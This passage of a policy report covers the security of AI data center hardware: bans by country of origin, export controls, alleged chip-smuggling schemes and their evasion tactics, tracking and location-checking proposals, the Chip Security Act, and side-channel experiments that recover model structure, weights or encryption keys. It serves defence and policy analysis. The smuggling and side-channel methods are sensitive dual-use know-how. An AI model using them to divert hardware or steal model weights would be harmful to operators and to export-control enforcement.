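The Commerce Department has a more forceful tool, a 2019 executive order that lets it block deals for information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. The best-known rule under the order, issued in January 2025, will keep Chinese and Russian software out of connected cars from model year 2027 and related hardware from model year 2030. The hardware ban starts later because carmakers need more time to replace hardware.

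IAPS wants Commerce to apply the same powers to data centers. The department would first map their supply chains with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, then write a rule that discourages buying key components from China. IAPS also proposes attaching conditions to export licenses, and to the authorizations that let approved foreign companies receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. These conditions would extend the policy to data centers outside the US, because they need American accelerators.

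Reuters reported in February 2026 that the Trump administration had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese equipment for American data centers ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Since then, the government has dealt with components separately, through the FCC's plan for transceivers and the August order on grid equipment. Separate rules can reflect the technical differences between parts, but they can also miss parts such as networked coolant pumps, which are neither transceivers nor grid equipment.

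### Bans by country of origin or testing

A ban's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on finding the tampered part. Sampling is unlikely to find five altered units in 100,000, and no inspection can reliably recognize a deliberate weakness in official firmware. A ban also reduces a rival government's power to cut off supplies, which testing can't do.

But country of origin is a crude guide to whether a part is safe. Cisco, whose equipment the NSA intercepted, is American, and so is AMI, whose firmware contained the most serious known BMC flaw. IAPS considers Chinese-made components especially risky but accepts that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Those products would still need testing under a ban. If the ban left only one or two suppliers, attackers would need to target fewer factories, and buyers would have less leverage to demand inspections.

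Testing can find accidental flaws as well as deliberate ones, whichever country a component comes from. It can also provide evidence against a particular supplier, which would make a later ban easier to justify. However, a clean result does little to rule out a careful attack on a few units.

The case for a ban is strongest when a part has firmware that its maker can update, has access to sensitive systems, and comes from a company that a hostile government can coerce. Even then, other suppliers need to be able to meet demand. Network switches and BMCs are better candidates for a ban than transformer tanks or cooling plates, for which spares and a second supplier would do more good. Carnegie Mellon University similarly argues for moving production of data center and energy technology back to the US "where risk prioritization requires it."

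A narrow ban requires knowing which products contain the banned parts, so the government should start with the map that IAPS proposes. Operators' supplier inventories could help build it, but the inventory in SP 800-161 only has to cover direct suppliers, which rarely include the company that wrote a pump controller's firmware.

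## Tracking components that are diverted

Inspections only help with parts that arrive. Smugglers divert restricted hardware to buyers who are not legally allowed to have it, and they usually leave false documents behind. A supplier withholds parts when it fills its own country's orders before those of foreign customers, and the only evidence of this may be a late delivery.

Almost all the public evidence on smuggling concerns accelerators and the servers that house them. Every smuggled server also contains a BMC, memory and network cards, and its new owner still has to buy power and cooling for it. Purchases of power and cooling can be easier to detect than the accelerators.

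### Whether China is holding back transformers

Gladstone forecast in 2025 that China would divert transformers, generators and other parts to its own AI sites. The available delivery data don't support this forecast. China exported about 65 billion yuan of transformers in 2025, over a third more than in 2024, according to Chinese customs figures. Shipping records for xAI's Colossus site also show that a large American AI company could still get Chinese transformers.

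Neither fact rules out selective withholding. Total exports can grow while American buyers wait longer, and part of the growth may come from higher prices.

A better test would compare delivery times by factory and destination. Suppose a Chinese factory's delivery time rises by 40 weeks for American buyers but only 10 for Brazilian buyers, while a South Korean factory's delivery time to American buyers rises by 15. Congestion at the Chinese factory would then explain about 10 of the 40 weeks, and higher American demand about 15. The remaining 15 weeks would need explaining, though tariffs or customs checks might account for them.

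No one seems to have published a comparison of this kind. Making one will become harder, because the August 2026 order on grid equipment may lead American buyers themselves to cancel purchases of Chinese equipment.

The United States, like China, can favor domestic orders. The Defense Production Act lets the US government move its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. Unlike China, the US does this openly, through published rules and marked orders.

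### What US export controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which hardware needs an export license. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) lists supercomputers, advanced accelerators and products containing them, certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and certain servers among the controlled items for data centers. The table shows how the controls generally apply to exports to China.

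| Component | Specific AI control? | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|---|
| HBM sold separately | Yes | Needs a license above a bandwidth limit |
| HBM inside an accelerator | Indirectly | Follows the accelerator's rules |
| Server with controlled accelerators | Yes | Needs a license as a complete product |
| BMC | No | Restricted mainly as part of a controlled server |
| Switches, network cards and transceivers | Generally no | Fall under lighter telecommunications and encryption rules |
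| Transformers, UPS units, pumps and chillers | Generally no | Restricted mainly by buyer or use |

BIS added HBM to its export controls in December 2024. The rule covers HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of chip area, which included every HBM stack in production at the time. It also applies to HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, because the US claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology.

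A part with no specific control can still need a license because of who is buying it. An American company generally needs a license to sell even an ordinary pump to a buyer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies. Other rules depend on what the exporter knows, and Morgan Lewis points out that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of a violation. A company that services or finances a smuggled server with that knowledge can also break the rules.

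These controls mainly follow the hardware, not its user. Chinese companies can legally rent accelerators in other countries, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 accelerators through a Japanese cloud company. Such a deal isn't diversion, and even a perfect tracking system wouldn't flag it, because the accelerators stay at their declared address.

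### How much restricted hardware reaches China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch allows for anywhere from 10% to 80% of it having been detected.

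Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, one involving former Supermicro executives and the other the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of these. If either allegation turned out to be badly wrong, the total would fall sharply.

Public records mostly catch much smaller deals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to study three routes:

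- Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted accelerators, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found that its owners may have ties to China.

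The 50 shipments average $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight accelerators. Even these are hard to spot because, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), universities often buy restricted accelerators in large orders covering many products and vendors. A reviewer who reads only the contract's title would miss the accelerators. C4ADS thinks its totals almost certainly understate the flow, since it counted only accelerators named in the documents.

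Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a supply network of 374 companies. Many of the notices named Nvidia products and appeared openly on official military procurement sites. These notices help investigators identify demand, but a request doesn't prove that anyone delivered the product.

### HBM stockpiles and disguised memory

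Among secondary components, HBM has the clearest record of efforts to get around controls, although much of this activity was legal. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM before expected restrictions. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Chinese buyers had acquired about 13 million memory stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. Purchases made before the rule took effect were not smuggling. Samsung memory in a new Chinese accelerator therefore does not prove smuggling, because it may have come from the stockpile.

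SemiAnalysis also alleged that companies outside China used the exemption for packaged memory by placing HBM beside a cheap processor, and that buyers in China then removed the memory for their own accelerators. Sellers could describe each package accurately in the paperwork and still conceal the purpose of the sale.

Investigators can look for missing memory by comparing the number of memory stacks that enter a packaging plant with the number of accelerators that leave it. If a plant receives 100,000 stacks, loses 10% to defects and puts eight in each accelerator, it should produce 11,250 accelerators. If it produces only 9,000, about 18,000 stacks are unaccounted for. They might still be in storage, so the comparison has to include the plant's inventory.

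### The Supermicro-related prosecution

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send restricted servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, its general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an alleged fixer. The Department of Justice announced the arrests of Liaw and Sun and described Chang as a fugitive (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors did not accuse Supermicro itself (Fortune, 2026). The case is unrelated to Bloomberg's disputed story about implants on Supermicro boards.

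eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* sets out the alleged route:

1. A Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered servers that it could legally buy.
2. Supermicro shipped them, often from the US, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1.
3. A logistics firm took off the original packaging and put the servers in unmarked boxes.
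4. The boxes went on to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025, which is 38 times the value of all 50 shipments that C4ADS found. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only this $510 million to China, but suggests that most of the rest went there too. The full $2.5 billion is often treated as the amount smuggled.

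The defendants allegedly also put nonworking replicas in Company-1's warehouses so that auditors would think the real servers were still there, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They allegedly continued the deception as they prepared for a Commerce Department visit in December 2025. No court has tested these claims yet, but they are specific enough to show which checks a determined smuggler would try to defeat.

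A separate case involves an alleged route through Thailand. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses three people of trying to buy restricted chips from a California company. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, puts the order at 600 chips worth $170 million. That is over $280,000 each, so the 600 items were probably servers with several accelerators each. Tracking records need to state whether they count servers or accelerators, because confusing the two can change the count by a factor of eight.

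### Registries and end-use checks

A registry lists each part's serial number, owner and location. When the owner sells or moves the part, someone updates the entry. If the part later turns up in China, investigators can look up who last reported having it. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* recommended such a registry for accelerators when known smuggling was still limited.

A registry is reliable only if its serial numbers are accurate and owners report changes. In the Supermicro-related case, the defendants allegedly used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. Reading the serial number electronically would defeat that trick, particularly if the accelerator signs its response with a built-in key. It would not help when an owner sells the hardware without reporting it. Repairs also cause honest errors, since a technician may move eight accelerators into a new server without updating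 the old server's entry.

End-use checks test whether a buyer's story is plausible. In May 2025, BIS listed warning signs for exporters, including a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the hardware it ordered. BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts for AI servers, enough to run roughly 6,700 accelerators at Colossus's ratio of about 1.5 kilowatts each. A smuggler could try to stay below this threshold by spreading orders among several smaller sites.

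Officials can also visit after delivery. Counting boxes is not enough, given the alleged replicas, but a better inspection can be simple. The inspector could choose servers at random, switch them on and compare their electronic serial numbers with the shipping list. If half the servers were replicas, a sample of seven would include at least one replica about 99% of the time. The inspection would only show where the servers were that day, so inspectors also need to return without much notice.

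### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in AI server shipments, but only in selected ones that they considered likely to be diverted. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice told Reuters about it, and five others in the server business said they knew of it. One source described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging or inside the servers.

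Unlike a registry, a tracker can reveal an unexpected route while the goods are still moving. But smugglers already look for trackers. In a court filing cited by Reuters, one alleged conspirator is quoted telling another to check servers carefully for them. Metal containers can block the signal, and batteries run out. A tracker in the packaging also stays behind if someone moves the server to an unmarked box.

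Putting the tracker inside the server solves the packaging problem, but an honest buyer who finds an undocumented radio on delivery can't easily tell a law-enforcement tracker from a spy's implant, and should refuse to install the server. Widespread use of hidden trackers would make these inspections harder to interpret, so it is better to keep them for shipments that investigators already have reason to suspect.

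### Checking location by response time

An accelerator can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. The exchange works like attestation, except that the random number comes from a landmark (a trusted server at a known place), which times the signed reply.

Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

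distance ≤ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If an accelerator answers a landmark in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. Even a radio link at the speed of light would need about 13 milliseconds. A relay in Singapore can't answer early on behalf of an accelerator in China because it doesn't have the accelerator's key.

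A slow reply is much less informative, because the accelerator may be in China or in Malaysia on a congested connection. An accelerator that never connects to the internet gives no reply, which could mean diversion, a power cut or a deliberately isolated site. Someone who extracts the key could answer from anywhere, although doing this for thousands of accelerators would be a lot of work.

The method could work for servers, BMCs and network cards that contain similar keys, but not for a bare transformer or a loose HBM stack. Operators of highly secure sites would have to let a signed message out of an otherwise closed network. This seems manageable because the message is small and can have a fixed format, but it adds a connection they must defend.

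Nvidia's position on feasibility is less clear than its trade group's. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster supports the rules, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. His account is easier to believe, though, because in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their accelerators across data centers and could indicate which country they are in.

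### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify that AI chips have not reached forbidden destinations. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

Congress is now trying to use the annual defense bill to require businesses to track their chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three chip bills. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text released on December 8 includes new tracking requirements and that the House could vote on the bill that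 week. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as one source of the bill's language. As of December 9, the bill had not become law.

The best guide to how the system might work is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defense bill in June. The December text may differ. Under the amendment, Commerce would have a year to require one of several kinds of check on exported chips:

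- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a reliable company, usually American, that it still has all the chips;
- location checks using a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that give Commerce enough confidence.

Commerce could also keep a registry of each chip's location and user, but would not have to. The amendment does not direct it to require kill switches or physical changes to the hardware.

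The amendment would do little to help track secondary components. It excludes ordinary processors, network switch chips and anything not meant for AI data centers. HBM may be covered because it shares an export classification with accelerators, but memory that isn't installed in a device can't respond to a location check, so Commerce would have to rely on audits or statements.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026) criticizes the March version for asking for "periodic" audits, which a site could prepare for, and for making the registry optional. She says she has no legal experience, but the alleged replicas support her point about audits. She calculates that stronger checks might not become mandatory until about four years after the law passes. That delay would give smugglers plenty of time to move hardware that has no location check.

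The defense bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. This would cover rental deals like Tencent's, which no location check would flag.

### Comparing customs records

Customs agencies in the exporting and importing countries record the same shipment. If Malaysia reports exporting $100 million of servers to a country that reports importing only $40 million from Malaysia, the other $60 million may have gone elsewhere. C4ADS's work shows that trade data can also reveal when shipments repeatedly follow the same route, such as entering Vietnam and soon leaving for Hong Kong.

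Import and export records often disagree even when no one is smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January, and two countries may record goods passing through a free-trade zone differently. Smugglers can also misdescribe the goods on both forms so that the records match.

The method works better for some secondary components than for others. Oil-filled transformers above 10,000 kVA have their own international customs code, so investigators can follow them fairly easily. Optical transceivers usually share a code with routers and switches, so a large rise in trade under that code could reflect a new AI cluster or an ordinary telecommunications upgrade.

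### Estimating accelerators from other equipment

Secondary components can help check what a buyer declares. If a company says it will install 10,000 accelerators at one site, the ratios from earlier sections give a rough list of what else it should need.

| Item | Ratio | Expected for 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, each with a BMC | One per 8 accelerators | 1,250 |
| Optical transceivers | 4 per accelerator | 40,000 |
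| Power | 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator | 15 megawatts |
| Cooling | About equal to power | 15 megawatts |

The transceiver ratio is for a three-layer network that uses copper cables for the shortest links, and the power ratio comes from Colossus. Fifteen megawatts of cooling would require at least 15 one-megawatt coolant distribution units. If the water warms by 10°C as it passes the chips, each liter carries away about 42 kilojoules, so the pumps have to move around 360 liters per second.

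If an inspector finds 24,000 transceivers and only 9 megawatts of power and cooling, each figure implies 6,000 accelerators at the ratios in the table, which suggests that 4,000 are missing. But the ratios vary. A site needs about two transceivers per accelerator if it has a small network and copper cables, or six if it has a large network that uses only fiber. Power ranges from about 1.3 kilowatts per accelerator in an older air-cooled server to 2 kilowatts in a newer rack, including some of the cooling.

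| Found at the site | Accelerators it could support |
|---|---|
| 24,000 transceivers | 4,000 to 12,000 |
| 9 megawatts of power | 4,500 to 6,900 |
| 9 megawatts of cooling | 4,500 to 6,900 |

The transceivers are consistent with the declared 10,000 accelerators, but the power capacity is not, because it would leave at least 3,100 of them unable to run at full load. The cooling adds little to the evidence from the power capacity, because engineers usually size both from the same plan.

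Smuggling is only one explanation for the shortfall. The company may be building the site in stages and storing accelerators until the next transformer arrives. It may also be keeping some as spares, or have legally resold others or moved them to another site. The inspector should ask for the serial numbers of the accelerators that are not running and inspect them in person.

A surplus can be misleading too. If the site has 80,000 transceivers, it may contain undeclared accelerators, but it may also have kept its old modules after upgrading to faster ones, or bought early for a second building. Spare electrical capacity could be for future expansion or for tenants with ordinary servers.

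Public cases show that such comparisons can be useful. Epoch AI estimates that the servers Company-1 bought contained about 80,000 accelerators. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the accelerators would need around 120 megawatts, the capacity of a large data center. Prosecutors say Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use all the servers it bought. Anyone who had asked to see its electricity contract might have noticed the problem before any servers left Taiwan.

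The Megaspeed case is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 accelerators, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would need roughly 75 megawatts to run. They could be in China, but they could also be in storage or awaiting installation, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

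### Comparing national chip and cooling imports

In *Pattern Recognition of Artificial Intelligence Hardware in Global Trade Data* (2026), Ramli, of the Asia School of Business in Kuala Lumpur, tried a similar comparison for whole economies, using the value of chip imports and the weight of cooling equipment imports. An economy that buys many chips but little cooling equipment might be passing the chips on instead of using them.

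Mainland China imported large amounts of both chips and cooling equipment. An unnamed "special administrative region", evidently Hong Kong, imported chips of high value but very little cooling equipment, and Ramli concluded that it mainly distributes the chips. That is probably true, but Hong Kong was a hub for the electronics trade long before the export controls, so the pattern doesn't show smuggling.

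The customs categories are a serious weakness of Ramli's ratio. The chip category covers every kind of integrated circuit, including those for phones and cars, but leaves out accelerators that arrive inside complete servers. The cooling category includes industrial dryers, sterilizers and water heaters, but not most air conditioners or chillers. The ratio could therefore barely change when an economy builds a large AI data center, and could shift because of a new food-processing plant.

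Ramli also looked for places whose imports predict later shipments to the region. The strongest links, in West Africa and the Caribbean, scored about 0.04, well below the paper's significance threshold of 0.10. He interprets the lack of a strong link as a sign that buyers deliberately spread their orders among many places. The simpler reading is that the test found nothing. A score above the threshold would also have counted as evidence of smuggling, so it is hard to see what result could have counted against the theory.

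A single author wrote the paper and posted it on his own website, and investigators should not use it to pick targets. The idea is still worth pursuing with narrower data. Comparing one company's server imports with its electricity contracts and cooling orders would avoid most of these problems.

### Why most alerts are false

As with altered parts, even a good test produces mostly false alarms when diversion is rare. Suppose investigators screen 2,000 shipments, of which 1% are going to a forbidden buyer. A test that detects 80% of diverted shipments and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones would flag 16 diverted shipments and 99 legitimate ones.

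| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 115 | 1,885 | 2,000 |

Only 16 of the 115 flags, or about 14%, are correct. For half to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. None of the methods here has a published error rate for AI hardware, so agencies should measure how often their flags are correct before they block shipments automatically.

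A second test helps if its errors have different causes from the first test's. Applying another test with the same error rates to the 115 flagged shipments would leave about 13 real cases and 5 false alarms. More than 70% of the remaining flags would be correct, but investigators would miss 7 of the 20 diverted shipments instead of 4. The improvement would be much smaller if the same innocent cause could trigger both tests. For example, a construction delay can explain both a missing electricity contract and a pile of uninstalled servers.

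Screening fewer shipments can work even better. If warning signs narrowed the search to 200 shipments that included all 20 diverted ones, the original test would flag 16 diverted shipments and only 9 legitimate ones. This advantage may not last, because smugglers can learn which routes and buyers attract attention.

### What a tracking plan should record

A useful tracking plan records different information for different components. Logging every movement of a pump, as one would for an accelerator, would be wasteful. For a transformer, delivery dates can matter more than the serial number.

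| Component | Record at purchase or delivery | Update when |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator with its HBM | Electronic serial number, public key for attestation, buyer, address | It moves, changes owner or misses a location check |
| Server and BMC | Board serial number and list of installed accelerators | A technician swaps parts or sends it for repair |
| HBM sold separately | Batch, number of stacks, packaging plant | The plant uses, scraps or resells stacks |
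| Switch or network card | Electronic serial number and assigned site | It changes site or owner |
| Optical transceiver | Model, batch and quantity | Stock changes through failures, upgrades or resale |
| Transformer or generator | Factory, order date, promised delivery date, capacity | The supplier changes the date, with the reason given |
| Cooling equipment | Capacity and site | It enters service, moves or retires |

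For transceivers and cooling equipment, totals by site are usually enough to reconcile inventories, so operators can keep serial numbers in their own records instead of reporting every unit to a government registry.

Buyers who suspect that a manufacturer is withholding equipment should pool their delivery records. One late transformer is weak evidence, but records from 50 buyers could show whether a factory treats American orders differently. An independent body could collect the delivery dates without revealing any buyer's construction plans to its competitors.

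The registry also needs protection, because a list of which accelerators, BMCs and network cards are at each site would help smugglers find stock to buy and help spies choose which shipments to intercept. Operators can give regulators the site and owner of each part, and keep records of its exact rack and purpose on their own systems.

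## What can be measured from nearby

Serial numbers and electricity contracts can reveal what hardware a site has. Someone near the machines may also be able to learn what they are computing, without logging in or touching anything, by measuring a side channel, which is an unintended physical output such as radio emission, power draw or sound.

Researchers have worked out the structure of small AI models from several meters away and recovered a few individual weights at closer range. They tested desktop computers and small devices, one at a time. No one seems to have published a similar result from a working AI data center.

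### How computation becomes a signal

When a chip replaces one stored number with another, some of the bits flip, and each flip takes a little current. The current therefore depends on the data as well as on the operation. It produces several kinds of signal:

- Clocks and memory circuits switch billions of times per second, so the metal around them acts as a weak radio transmitter. The workload changes the strength of the signal, much as an AM radio station varies its signal to carry sound.
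- The cable that powers a GPU can carry around 30 amperes, and the magnetic field around it rises and falls with the current.
- Changes in power draw travel back along the supply cable, where other equipment on the same circuit can pick them up.
- Some parts of a power supply vibrate as the current changes, and fans speed up as the chips get warmer.
- Warm exhaust air or water shows how hard the machines are working overall, but temperatures take seconds or minutes to change.

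An AI model is a series of layers, and each type of layer uses memory in its own pattern. One recording can therefore show which layers ran and in what order. Weights are much harder to recover. The attacker has to guess a weight, predict how the signal should vary across many known inputs, and compare the prediction with recordings. The right guess should match best, but the signal is noisy, so finding that guess can take millions of recordings.

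### Distance and noise

Far from its source, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. At 100 meters it is 10,000 times weaker than at 1 meter. Closer in, the fields follow more complicated rules and often fade faster. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, use a standard formula for where the simple rule begins:

distance = 2 × (size of the source)² ÷ wavelength

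For a GPU chip 2.5 centimeters across and a wavelength of 12 centimeters, the simple rule begins at about 1 centimeter. But the paper acknowledges that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If a whole 30-centimeter graphics card acts as the antenna, the rule begins at 1.5 meters.

A data hall also contains thousands of similar machines, which add noise. Suppose an attack on a single machine needs 2 million recordings, and most of the noise comes from one other machine. With 1,000 such machines nearby, all doing unrelated work, the attack would need about 2 billion recordings. Collecting them at ten per second would take more than six years.

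Some information can still be measured despite the other machines. In a training run, accelerators start and finish each step together, so their power draw rises and falls together, and adding machines makes this pattern stronger. Someone measuring the site's power line might learn when a run starts and stops and how long each step takes, but could not recover any of the model's weights.

### Experiments on AI hardware

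Early attacks needed a sensor almost touching the hardware. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) describes using a magnetic sensor to recover the full structure of several well-known image-recognition models from a GPU. The sensor had to be within millimeters of the GPU's power cable.

Two later teams attacked small devices made for products such as cameras and robots. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, studied Google's Edge TPU, a chip that draws about 2 watts. They removed the fan and heat sink and scanned the chip for the spot with the strongest signal. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, went further and recovered weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards, again with a probe close to the chip.

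*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, reports the longest range for recovering a model's structure. Their system, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and a radio receiver that fit in a backpack. They tested it on 260 previously unseen models running on five types of Nvidia gaming GPU.

| Experiment | Device | Distance | What it recovered | Result |
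|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TPUXtract* | Google Coral board | Probe over the chip | Structure | 99.91% of settings correct |
| *BarraCUDA* | Two Nvidia Jetson boards | Probe over the chip | Weights | About 5 to 6 minutes of analysis per weight |
| *Kraken*, close range | Nvidia Jetson board | Probe over the chip | Weights | All 288 weights in one layer |
| *Kraken*, longer range | Desktop RTX 4090 GPU | 1 meter, through glass | Traces of three weights | One weight identified outright |
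| ModelSpy | Five desktop GPUs | 1 meter | Structure | 97.6% for layers, 94.0% for settings |

ModelSpy's layer score is the share of the recording that it matched to the right type of layer. The settings include the size of a filter and the number of attention heads. In further tests on one of the GPUs, an RTX 3060 Ti, the scores depended on the surroundings.

| Condition | Layers | Settings |
|---|---|---|
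| Clear line of sight | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 1 meter away | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| 5 meters away | About 87% | 81.7% |
| 7 meters away | 42.3% | Not stated |

An ordinary concrete wall made little difference. The drop between 5 and 7 meters is surprisingly steep, because the signal's power should only halve over that distance. The system apparently works well until the signal is too weak to distinguish from the noise, and then fails quickly. This limit depends on the equipment. Xiao and colleagues report that a dish antenna worked from more than 10 meters in a preliminary test.

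ModelSpy has other weaknesses. When the team trained it on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, the average layer score fell to 70.5%. It also struggles with layer types that were not in its training data, which may be the ones a company most wants to hide. Large language models usually run on many GPUs at once, a case the team left to future work.

### How close these attacks are to stealing a model

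*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side-channel attacks, reports that *BarraCUDA* needed about 15 million recordings, collected over 10 days, and then up to six minutes of analysis per weight. At six minutes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would take about 11 million years of computing, or about 11 years if the work were split across a million computers.

*Kraken* made the close-range attack much more efficient, mainly by modeling how groups of calculations draw power together. The attack typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, though one weight took only about 10,000. However, the test model had only two layers, and the team chose inputs that made each weight easier to isolate.

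The longer-range test used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and 2 million recordings. For the three weights tested, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among the candidates. To get these rankings, the team assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights combined in each measured result, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. Without that knowledge, an attacker might have to test about 22 trillion combinations for every weight. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak at this range is not yet practical.

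They also point out that a thief doesn't always need the whole model. Many companies start from a free public model and train a small set of additional weights for their own purpose. A thief would need only the additional weights, perhaps a million for a small model. This makes side channels a more realistic threat to a company that adapts public models than to one that trains a frontier model from scratch.

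Power-line research has come closer to data center conditions. In 2018, Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren showed that a company renting space in a shared data center could estimate its neighbors' power use from tiny voltage ripples at its own servers. They tested this on a small group of ordinary servers, not on AI hardware in a commercial building. The estimates could help a saboteur choose when to overload a circuit, but they don't reveal a model's structure or weights.

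Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who also attacked Google's Edge TPU, argue that physical access to small devices allows attacks that are "not feasible in cloud or data center environments." This is fair for attacks that require removing a heat sink, because a data center accelerator would overheat without its cooling and someone would probably notice. The argument applies less well to attackers who are allowed to touch the machines, such as technicians, or to antennas in the next room.

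### Why keys are likelier targets than weights

The earlier estimates for a hidden leak assumed a speed of 1,000 bits per second, at which a terabyte of weights would take 250 years to leak and an encryption key a quarter of a second. How realistic that speed is depends on whether the attacker only listens or has also compromised something inside the machine. Malicious software or a tampered part can deliberately vary the machine's activity to send data through the side channel.

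*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute [MIRI], 2026) collects speeds from published experiments with such transmitters. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) adds a slower example that uses a GPU's magnetic field. The table shows how long it would take to send a key or a terabyte of weights at each speed.

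| Deliberate transmitter | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's magnetic field, up to 35 centimeters | 133 | 2 seconds | 1,900 years |
| Power line, using only software | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| Radio from memory chips, through 15 centimeters of concrete | 100,000 | 3 milliseconds | 2.5 years |
| Radio from memory chips, at very close range | 300,000 | 1 millisecond | 10 months |
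| Hidden ultrasound device, through 6 centimeters of steel | 17 million | 15 microseconds | 5 days |

Covert transmission can therefore exceed 1,000 bits per second. The memory experiment used ordinary memory chips, and ten months is short enough for a patient state to consider. If ten servers could send different parts of a model on separate frequencies, the transfer would take one month. The ultrasound device is faster, but someone would have to plant it against clean, flat metal and put a receiver on the other side, and an inspector might find them.

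Limited bandwidth gives weights strong protection against an attacker who only listens, fairly strong protection against malicious software, and weak protection against purpose-built hardware inside the building. It gives keys almost no protection, since even the slowest channel in the table can leak a key in two seconds.

Keys are also easier to recover by listening alone, because a machine may use the same key millions of times and an attacker can combine recordings of many uses. The basic method is well established. In 2013, Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered a 4,096-bit key from a laptop within an hour, using a microphone 4 meters away. However, a data hall is far noisier than their laboratory, and none of the experiments on AI hardware described above recovered an encryption key.

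Frequent key changes help against a listener, who has to start collecting recordings again after each change. They help less against malicious software, which can send every new key as soon as it appears. A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted data.

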